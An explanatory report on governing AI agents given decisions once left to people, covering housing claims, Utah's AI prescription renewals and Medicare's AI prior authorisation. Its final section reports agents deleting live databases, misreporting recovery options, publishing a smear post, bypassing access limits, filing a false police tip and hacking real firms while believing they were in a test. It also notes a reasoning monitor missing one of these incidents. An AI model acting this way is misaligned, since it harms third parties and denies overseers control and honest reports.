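# Governing AI agents that make decisions once left to human judgement

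## What does it mean to hand a judgement to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as email, web browsers, databases or payment systems. For example, an agent might read a tenant's application for housing benefit, check the benefit records, write to the landlord and pay the money, whereas a chatbot that only answers a question about housing benefit is not an agent in this sense. Companies and public bodies now give agents work of this kind, some of which used to depend on a person's judgement. Most of the law that governs such work assumes that a person does it, or that software only advises the person who does. Whether that law still works depends on what passes from the person to the agent.

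Researchers have not settled on a definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s, and two leading AI companies still define agents differently. OpenAI describes a system that independently completes tasks for someone, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four UK regulators, draws a practical boundary in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). Under its definition, a system that looks things up is an agent only if it uses what it finds inside a loop of planning and acting.

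An AI agent runs in a simple loop. It is usually built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language. The model can only write, so it relies on ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding, to act. The scaffolding supplies the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a plan and then a request to use one of the tools. The scaffolding carries out the request and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before writing its next request. This continues until the model judges that the goal has been met, a limit is reached or a person's input is required.

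### A claim for housing help, step by step

English councils make Housing Payments to tenants whose benefits do not cover their housing costs. The scheme replaced an older one in April 2026. *Crisis and Resilience Fund*, the Department for Work and Pensions' guidance, gives the example of a couple called Thom, who live with a girl of seven and a boy of five in a four-bedroom house. The benefit rules expect children that young to share a room, so the Thoms count as having two spare bedrooms, which takes 25% off the rent their benefit can cover. Mrs Thom uses a wheelchair, and a public grant paid for major adaptations to the house. Suppose a council officer gives an AI agent the Thoms' application and tells it to deal with the claim.

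The agent plans to confirm entitlement, work out the shortfall, collect evidence, set the award, notify the couple and make the payment. Its first tool call checks the benefit records, because only people entitled to Housing Benefit, or to Universal Credit (the main benefit for working-age people) with an element for rent, can have a Housing Payment. The Thoms receive the rent element, so the agent moves on to the next step, as a clerk would have done without hesitating.

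Even here, a clerk can matter. Another case in the guidance is Sarah, who is 24, has lost working hours and receives neither benefit, so the council must refuse her claim under the rule. It then checks whether she could claim Universal Credit, finds that she earns too much, helps her apply to a separate crisis scheme for her arrears and refers her for budgeting advice. An agent with the goal of deciding Housing Payment claims could correctly stop at the refusal.

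The council next adds up the household's income and subtracts the spending it considers reasonable, though there is no formula for "reasonable". A High Court ruling, *R v Sandwell MBC, ex parte Hardy*, also requires councils to consider the purpose of each disability benefit and whether the family has already committed the money to the costs of disability. So the agent cannot simply count the Thoms' Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, as income. If the figures look odd, it can write to the couple for more evidence, read the reply and calculate again. Buckinghamshire Council's *Crisis and Resilience Fund policy* lists what its staff may ask for, including proof of rent, details of spending and evidence of exceptional circumstances, but the staff decide when they have enough.

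The council then has to decide the award. Software can apply the upper limit, which is that a payment towards rent should not exceed the housing part of the benefit. Below that limit it has little to calculate with, because the guidance deliberately leaves "housing costs" and "further financial assistance" undefined and each council chooses how long payments last. For the Thoms, the guidance recommends considering an award that lets them stay, because a smaller house would need the same expensive adaptations. In another case, a couple called Smith have found a cheaper home in a different area, but their 15-year-old is partway through her GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at 16, and would have to change schools. A council may decide to pay until she has finished, but somebody has to weigh her exams against public money, and there is no formula for doing that.

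The hardest part for an agent may be noticing something that no step in its plan looks for. Suppose that Mrs Thom, in her emailed reply about the rent, mentions that the landlord has given the family notice. An agent could file the email as proof of rent, pay the award and complete every step without recognising that the family may be about to lose their home. Councils should train staff to recognise applicants who are homeless or about to be, because other legal duties may then begin. Under the *Homelessness code of guidance for local authorities*, a council must make inquiries once it has "reason to believe" that someone who asks it for help in obtaining accommodation may be homeless. Those inquiries can depend on whether the person is "vulnerable", which legislation does not define. *Advising on vulnerability and priority need*, by the housing charity Shelter, explains that the council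 has to compare the applicant with an ordinary person made homeless.

### Rules and judgement

Applying a rule means finding the facts and reading off the result, and two competent clerks with the same file should agree. The rest of the Thoms' case calls for judgement, which means weighing conflicting reasons, handling cases the rule's writers did not foresee, and knowing when to stop and ask.

At least one study has measured how much judgement goes into assigning housing services. *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023) examined how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned homeless households to services between 2007 and 2014, when no formula bound them. The researchers predicted each assignment using short decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no questions at most four deep. The trees matched 9,481 of 12,546 decisions, and the researchers treat the other 3,065, nearly a quarter,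 as discretion. In 688 of these, caseworkers chose transitional housing, the longer and more intensive service, where the trees predicted emergency shelter. The researchers estimate that this choice cut those households' risk of returning to homelessness by more than it would have for households picked at random from the same pool. In another 749 cases, caseworkers chose emergency shelter where the trees predicted transitional housing, with no significant loss.

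Those gains are model estimates, since nobody could observe the same household in both services. "Discretion" here means whatever a very short rule fails to predict, so it includes decisions that follow longer rules. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a larger statistical model scored 0.95 for shelter and 0.94 for transitional housing, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 for the short trees. The caseworkers were therefore fairly consistent, but in a way too complex for four questions to capture. This is evidence against the idea that software can never reproduce judgement. But patterns in past cases are a poor guide to applicants whose circumstances are new, and those applicants are the reason councils keep discretion.

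Language models have so far done worse on consistency. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had several models compare pairs of real homeless households and built rankings from the answers. The rankings changed from run to run, differed between models and disagreed with the official vulnerability scores. They also predicted caseworkers' actual allocations less well than those scores, which were not good predictors themselves. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the result doesn't show how current systems would perform.

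A follow-up by the same group, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for its method, which separates two ways a ranking can be unreliable. A model may contradict itself within one run by placing household A above B, B above C, and C above A. The group measures this with ζ = 1 − T/T<sub>max</sub>, where T is the number of such circles and T<sub>max</sub> is the largest number possible. Five households allow at most five circles, so a single one gives ζ = 0.8. A model may also give a different order each time it runs. On housing and emergency-room cases, Llama was always the most consistent within a run and Qwen across runs, so a council that tested only one kind of consistency would pick a different model depending on which it tested.

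Even if the average result is tolerable, a family whose place in the queue depends on how a program happens to break a circle has received an arbitrary decision, and one system can repeat that wrong across a whole city. The researchers acknowledge that consistency has its own limit, because a judge with a perfectly steady bias would pass both tests.

### Advising, deciding and acting

An AI agent can advise, decide or act. It advises when it drafts an award for an officer to accept or change, decides when it sets the award itself, and acts when it sends the money and the letter. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that responsibility under existing regulation does not shift while the AI only analyses and presents information, because a person makes the final decision, at least in theory. They add that people may come to rubber-stamp what they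 see. They consider a system fully autonomous once it makes decisions and carries them out without human approval.

This distinction is harder to maintain with agents than it was with older advisory software, because an agent acts while preparing its advice. While drafting a recommendation for the Thoms, it may write to their landlord and so reveal to him that they are short of money. An officer will approve the award, but the agent will have sent the letter without anyone's approval.

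Reed and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", the power to set the aim, which the user keeps, from "solution autonomy", the power to choose the means, which the agent receives. Much of a clerk's contribution was in choosing the means, such as whom to ring, what to ask and when to drop a line of inquiry. A council can hand all of those choices to an agent and still truthfully report that its staff make every decision on awards.

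### Levels of autonomy

An agent's autonomy is how much it may do before a person must approve or can intervene. Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The DRCF uses five levels, which the right-hand column below applies to housing claims.

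| Level | What the system does | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Answers one request, with no initiative, memory or outside action | Summarises the Thoms' application |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and uses approved tools, but leaves execution to a person | Checks the records and proposes an award |
| Operator | Runs a bounded task from start to finish once a person authorises it | Gathers evidence, sets and pays the award, reports back |
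| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompts, with human approval for high-impact decisions | Finds struggling tenants in council data, prepares their claims, asks before each award |
| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help | Runs the whole fund, subject to a budget limit and a kill switch |

In March 2026 the regulators placed most practical uses at the assistant and operator levels and called the top two levels largely theoretical. That description may not stay accurate. By July, Reed and colleagues had cited a newspaper report that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself.

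*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by what is left for the user to do. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At successive levels the user becomes a collaborator, who shares planning and execution; a consultant, whom the agent asks for preferences; an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential; and finally an observer, who can read a log and switch the agent off. These terms are easy to confuse with the DRCF's, because "operator" and "collaborator" refer to the person here but to the machine in the DRCF's scale.

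The two frameworks also differ in what they measure. The DRCF's levels reflect sophistication as well as independence, so higher levels add memory, initiative and self-improvement. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. On their account, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a crude one that runs calculations all day unsupervised has high autonomy. Their approach is the better starting point for governance because it makes autonomy a choice for which someone can be held accountable, such as a council's decision to make an officer an approver when the same model could have run with the officer as a collaborator.

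However, a weakness of their approver level, which they list as an open problem, is that the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. In the Thoms' case, it has to see that a remark about an eviction notice matters. The approver level is meant to keep judgement with the officer, but it still depends on the agent's judgement about what to send for approval.

### Who is responsible, and where the rules run out

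Such a claim involves several parties. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the council. The user is the person who gives the agent its task, here the officer. An affected person is anyone the agent's action has consequences for, whether or not they use the agent. Here the affected people are the Thoms, their children and, arguably, the landlord.

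Terms for these parties vary. Reed and colleagues call the company that trains the model the "developer" and reserve "deployer" for the firms between the developer and the council that adapt the model to a purpose. The council is then the "user" and the Thoms are "recipients". Reed and colleagues name the middle firms separately because the parties know different things. The developer knows how the model tends to fail but not how it will be used, and the council, which knows how it uses the model, may never hear about those failures.

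That scattering helps to explain three kinds of governance gap. The first is where no rule applies. UK financial regulation covers the firm that uses an agent, but suppliers further up the chain hold much of the knowledge and control. Reed and colleagues want regulators to cover those suppliers too. The second is where a rule applies but does not fit. The UK's regime for senior managers in finance holds individuals responsible on the premise that they can foresee and control risks, but a 2026 review for the financial regulator warned that delegation to agents may make it impossible to identify who is in fact responsible. The third is where a rule fits but is not in force or not enforced. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its original text delayed its main obligations, those for high-risk AI systems, until August 2026 at the earliest. Until then, a benefits office in an EU country could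 run such a system without having to meet any of those obligations.

Definitions alone can leave gaps in governance. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven legal and policy frameworks, found no widely adopted binding definition of agentic AI, and judged the existing definitions both too broad and too narrow. For example, the G7 group of governments aims its guiding principles at the most advanced foundation and generative models. These principles cover a state-of-the-art model used only to write text, but not an older, smaller model that a developer has placed in a loop with permission to change a live database. The EU's data protection supervisor defines "agentic AI" too narrowly, reserving the term for systems that coordinate several agents, which would exclude a single agent working through the Thoms' claim. The AI Act's definition of an AI system is wide enough to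 cover that agent, but it also covers a great deal of software that never acts, and the Act has no separate category for agents.

Osmond and Jego propose defining agents by their construction, as systems that run in a repeated cycle and have access to tools. They reject the idea of autonomy as a sliding scale because, they argue, moving from a single answer to a continuing loop is a change of structure. This is a better test of what counts as an agent than how advanced the model is. But it is not enough on its own, and their own proposed definition includes "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree. An agent that reorders stationery and an agent that settles a family's rent may share every component. They differ in how far each may go before a person steps in, and in whether it makes high-stakes decisions, those that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, income,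 home, legal position or safety.

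## Which judgements have AI agents already taken over?

In January 2026, two American programmes gave AI a part in decisions about medical care. In Utah, an AI agent from the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions. In six other states, Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, began paying companies to use AI to help review certain treatments before it agrees to cover them. If the state allows it, Doctronic's agent will eventually send prescriptions to pharmacies without waiting for a doctor. Medicare's systems make recommendations, and only a clinician can refuse payment.

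### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic argues that renewing a prescription is mostly routine. Doctors often do it without speaking to the patient, or after a standard set of questions, and nearly every county in Utah is short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how Doctronic's AI agent handles renewals instead. The patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The agent reads the label, matches the name and searches Surescripts, a network of prescription records, for anything more recent. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If the comparison supports a renewal, the agent approves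 a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it refers the patient to a doctor.

The agent cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it can renew 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

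Much of this work involves following rules, such as checking whether the Thoms receive the right benefit. But a patient who mentions feeling tired may be describing a side effect, a worsening illness or a bad week, and the agent has to recognise when the remark matters.

State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Doctronic needed an exemption. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the profession's regulator also signs. *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office's guide to these trials, says they are concentrated in medicine because AI tools can now do far more than the rules on clinical care anticipated. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that, for Doctronic, the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct as long as the company keeps to its contract.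 Patients can still sue, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside its own funds.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that eleven of the board's members wanted the programme halted because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a fair answer in April, but it won't be once the agent starts sending renewals directly to pharmacies, which is the purpose of the trial. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

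### What the Utah results show

In May, the state published results from the first five months, when doctors were checking every case. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate. The agent declined to renew in the remaining 28%. Doctors thought it was right in 69% of these cases and too cautious in 31%.

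Out of every 100 requests, the agent recommended about 70 renewals that at least one doctor supported and about two that neither doctor supported. It held back the other 28, though doctors thought about nine of those could have gone ahead.

The 91% is a better guide than the 97%. Only disagreements went to a second doctor, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and based their decisions on the information the agent had collected. A doctor can notice a missing answer and ask for it, but is less likely to notice a problem that the agent's questions didn't prompt the patient to mention.

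Still, doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. The state has begun an independent evaluation. If it confirms this result, the agent's recommendations would be about as acceptable to a doctor as a colleague's. This is the best evidence for the programme so far, but it covers doctors' opinions of the agent's decisions, not what happened to the patients.

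There is much less evidence about the effects on patients. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements between its agent and the doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to break the system found potential vulnerabilities, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later stages.

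The case for Doctronic's prescription-renewal agent depends on its benefits. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. These are a vendor's figures, and Pavelle says the difficulty includes being unable to afford the drug, which faster renewal does not solve. To test whether the agent helps, the state would have to find out whether patients who use it miss fewer doses than similar patients who don't.

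Doctronic's earlier evidence concerned a different task. In a study of 500 online urgent-care visits, with the company's founders among its authors, the agent's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Assessing a new complaint is different from checking whether someone who has taken the same tablet for years has slowly developed a side effect.

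### Medicare's reviews of treatment

Under prior authorisation, an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. Medicare used to require this for only a short list of procedures. Its new trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, extends the requirement to treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for covering wounds. The trial covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

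Medicare had reason to look more closely at some of the treatments in its trial of AI review. Average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the trial's treatments in 2024.

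The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose one company for each state. A doctor sends the company a request with the patient's records, and the company's software helps check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. A doctor who treats the patient without asking first faces a similar review before Medicare pays. CMS requires a licensed clinician, not the software, to make any recommendation to refuse payment. Emergency care is exempt.

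Formally, then, the AI only advises, but critics doubt that this protects patients. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports their argument that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to the software. This is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Critics also object that the companies' tools are proprietary, so the doctor making a request cannot see how the software assessed it. A useful test would be to measure how often the companies' clinicians overrule the software, the counterpart of the agreement rate that Utah publishes.

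The companies also have a financial reason to refuse requests. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that CMS calculates their pay from requests that did not lead to a paid claim. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used to Deny Medicare Patients Care*, a HEALTH CARE un-covered piece by a critic of the programme, puts their share at up to 25% of the savings and quotes a warning from CMS's actuary that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but denials that no one appeals carry no such penalty.

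Much of what the public knows about the programme's early months comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), published by EFF, describes widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. EFF opposes how CMS runs the programme, but CMS's own letters support part of EFF's account. Hanson reports that between January and March, CMS confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it found questionable.

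Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state, had such severe back pain that he could not walk. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the company reviewing his request for a steroid injection took three weeks to refuse it, and that getting it approved took another four. It is unclear from his case alone whether the software, a clinician or a badly organised office caused the refusal.

There is better evidence on the programme's overall effect. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared how use of the treatments changed after the launch in the six states and in the rest of the country. They did this so that a nationwide trend would not count as an effect of the programme. In the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other treatments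 by 19.5%. TechTarget reports no significant change in services that did not need prior authorisation, which makes it more likely that the programme caused the fall.

But the study measures the effect of making doctors ask for permission, so it is weak evidence about the AI itself. Some doctors may have stopped offering a treatment once they had to request it, and a programme with human reviewers and no software might have had a similar effect. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the treatments patients no longer received were wasteful or necessary, so nobody can say whether the 15% fall is a success.

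Medicare requires a clinician for refusals, and Doctronic's agent sends the cases it declines to a doctor, but the risks differ. In Medicare, a mistaken refusal would deprive a patient of treatment. In Doctronic's Utah programme, the more dangerous mistake is usually an approval, such as renewing a drug that has begun to harm the patient, and the agent will eventually approve renewals on its own.

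### How an agent's authority grows

Utah grants medical software independence in stages, each of which looks like a small step from the last. No one in the state has decided to let software practise medicine unsupervised.

In October 2026, Utah went further with an app from Nolla Health that treats acne. The patient scans their face and enters their medical history, and the app scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), this made Utah the first state to let AI prescribe a medicine without a doctor writing the prescription. Doctronic can only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The two companies' agreements reduce doctors' involvement in much the same way.

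| Doctors' involvement | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Check every case before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 in each group of drugs | First 100 patients |
| Check every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Check a sample afterwards | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

In Feng and colleagues' terms, the doctor starts as an approver and ends as an observer. The largest change comes when doctors review prescriptions after they are issued instead of before, because the patient may already have taken the drug by the time a doctor sees a mistake.

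The early stages are also too small to reveal rare errors. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in every thousand renewals, there is about a 78% chance that none will appear in the first 250. Once doctors check only a random 10% of cases, about nine in ten mistakes will be in cases they don't check. At first, Doctronic could have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each drug on its list. Utah changed this to 250 for each group of drugs, which is an improvement, but a group may still contain a drug that hardly anyone has renewed.

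To advance, a company also has to meet performance targets. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla's app must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time. It must also catch every case that requires a doctor, such as a patient who is pregnant or under 18. Doctronic has a separate agreement, but whether its agent would meet a 95% target depends on how agreement is counted. It would miss the target on the first doctor's opinion but meet it once the second doctor's opinion was counted.

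An agent's authority can also grow without a new stage. Doctors had found some of the agent's referrals too cautious, and Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response. That may well be right for those patients, but it would also move decisions from doctors to the agent, and the adjusted agent would differ slightly from the one doctors had tested. Utah's AI office says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases, which removes one bad motive but does not settle how cautious an agent should be.

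The range of work is also growing. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, after excluding them at first for safety. Utah has also approved August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which plans exercises for women with pelvic floor problems. In its slides, the state asked the licensing board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

Utah has also taken back some authority, removing two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Nolla met the licensing board before its launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee its reviews. If Nolla's app causes serious harm, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors check every prescription. A company needs the state's approval to move to a later stage, and Fierce Healthcare found that Doctronic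 was still in its first stage seven months after the launch. These controls are better than those a company would face if it switched off its own approval step.

Every prescription must carry a licensed doctor's name, and Utah's AI office treats a doctor as having approved a renewal if the agent followed a protocol that doctors set. This gives patients and pharmacists someone to contact. In the later stages, though, the named doctor may never have looked at the case, and could be held responsible for a renewal even though nobody had considered whether it was right for that patient.

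Medicare's trial could also grow by adding treatments while still requiring a clinician to make every refusal. HEALTH CARE un-covered says CMS reportedly plans to include cancer services, MRI scans and air ambulances. Unless the companies hire more reviewers, each clinician would have less time to question the software's recommendations. Wrongly refusing these treatments could also do far more damage than wrongly refusing those already in the trial.

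## How do agents fail when nobody checks each step?

When Utah measured how often Doctronic's agent went wrong, doctors were still checking every renewal. Other organisations have let agents run for hours or days without such checks, and since mid-2025 several of those runs have ended badly. The agents misjudged the task, exceeded their authority, treated a real setting as a test, carried an early error through later steps, or failed together in groups. Some incidents involve more than one of these failures. Attackers can also cause failures through prompt injection, planting instructions in material an agent reads, but in most of the cases below nobody was trying to mislead the agent.

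### Misjudging the task

In 2025 Anthropic began an experiment called Project Vend, in which it put its AI model, Claude, in charge of a small vending machine in its office. Claude had to choose the stock, set prices and make a profit. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Agents*, Claude found suppliers for the speciality drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. By the end of the month the business had lost money.

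Any one of those discounts could pass for good service. Claude seems to have treated its job as pleasing customers rather than running a business. Anthropic later tried again with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent as chief executive, and the results in its own office improved substantially. That success was a poor guide to how the system would do with other users. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

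The losses were small and easy to see, but an agent could file the Thoms' eviction notice as proof of rent without anyone noticing.

### Exceeding authority

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, grades incidents partly by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries its user intended. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit crossed a boundary its user had stated outright. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with the agent and had told it to change nothing more without his permission. It deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him wrongly that he could not restore it. Lemkin was working with the agent daily, so he found out quickly, and he recovered the data. Replit apologised, separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent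 can plan but not make changes. The separate databases and the planning mode matter more than a better-worded instruction would, because Lemkin's instruction was already clear.

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending went down for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon disputes that this was an AI failure and blamed user error. It said an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company then required a second person to review access to live systems. The two accounts are compatible, since Kiro chose the deletion and the engineer's permissions made it possible.

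Sometimes nobody has set limits on what an agent may do. In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, free software for personal AI agents, offered some code to Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned the code down because the project wanted a person behind each contribution. The agent looked into his past work, published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, and posted him a link, so he saw the attack almost at once. The agent's anonymous owner later said they had not told it to write the post, and shut the agent down. Shambaugh had never agreed to deal with an agent, and he had no way of finding out whose it was.

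Anthropic found milder cases of overreach when it reviewed its own tests and internal use. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude running commands on a server, submitting forms it should not have and getting around access limits on real websites. The company calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one version of Claude met an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in the university's server and used the flaw to finish the calculations. Another version used access tokens from a local government's property map to reach data that the public has to pay for.

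Many of these cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. A clerk given an impossible task would usually go back to whoever set it, but an agent may have nobody to ask and a goal that rewards finishing. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, began removing training exercises that encourage Claude to get around restrictions, and introduced measures to block such actions. In the company's tests, the measures blocked every reported case, but this is weak evidence that they would block new ones.

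### Treating a real setting as a test

In one case from the October review, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18, 2026, without trying to get around a restriction. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Claude wrote that the sender recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a particular street, although the page described no suspect. From the transcript, Anthropic thinks that Claude was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company as saying that Claude's instructions barred logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out forms.

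The tip went to spam, and no investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the delay unacceptable. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic ended that testing process and added a validation step for future tests. After the October disclosures, the Trump administration said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

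The same confusion did more damage in tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

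In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, found the real company online and broke in, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four runs, and each time it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real but carried on. In another exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a real company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the system was real. However, when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

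Anthropic found these incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. In August it found another incident, from January. The company suspended its cybersecurity evaluations as soon as it found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that it has since built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

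### An early error carried through later steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single uncorrected mistake spoils the result, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents correct some mistakes, which makes the formula's estimate too low. But a wrong conclusion stays in the agent's record, where it can lead to more wrong conclusions.

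Claude Mythos 5 went wrong in this way in another of the misconfigured exercises. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it wrote that if the internet was real, this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, and never revisited that conclusion. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and thought that getting one required a phone number, so it tried to find money to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email service and published the package. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. When automated scanners installed the package, Claude took them for part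 of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, since Claude had acted on a false belief that the company had given it. By September, Anthropic had changed its view. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the earlier steps, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. This is good evidence that the earlier steps had distorted the model's interpretation of each new output.

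But the false belief does not explain everything. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of danger, made the same mistake and missed the incident because it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real.

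### Failures between several agents

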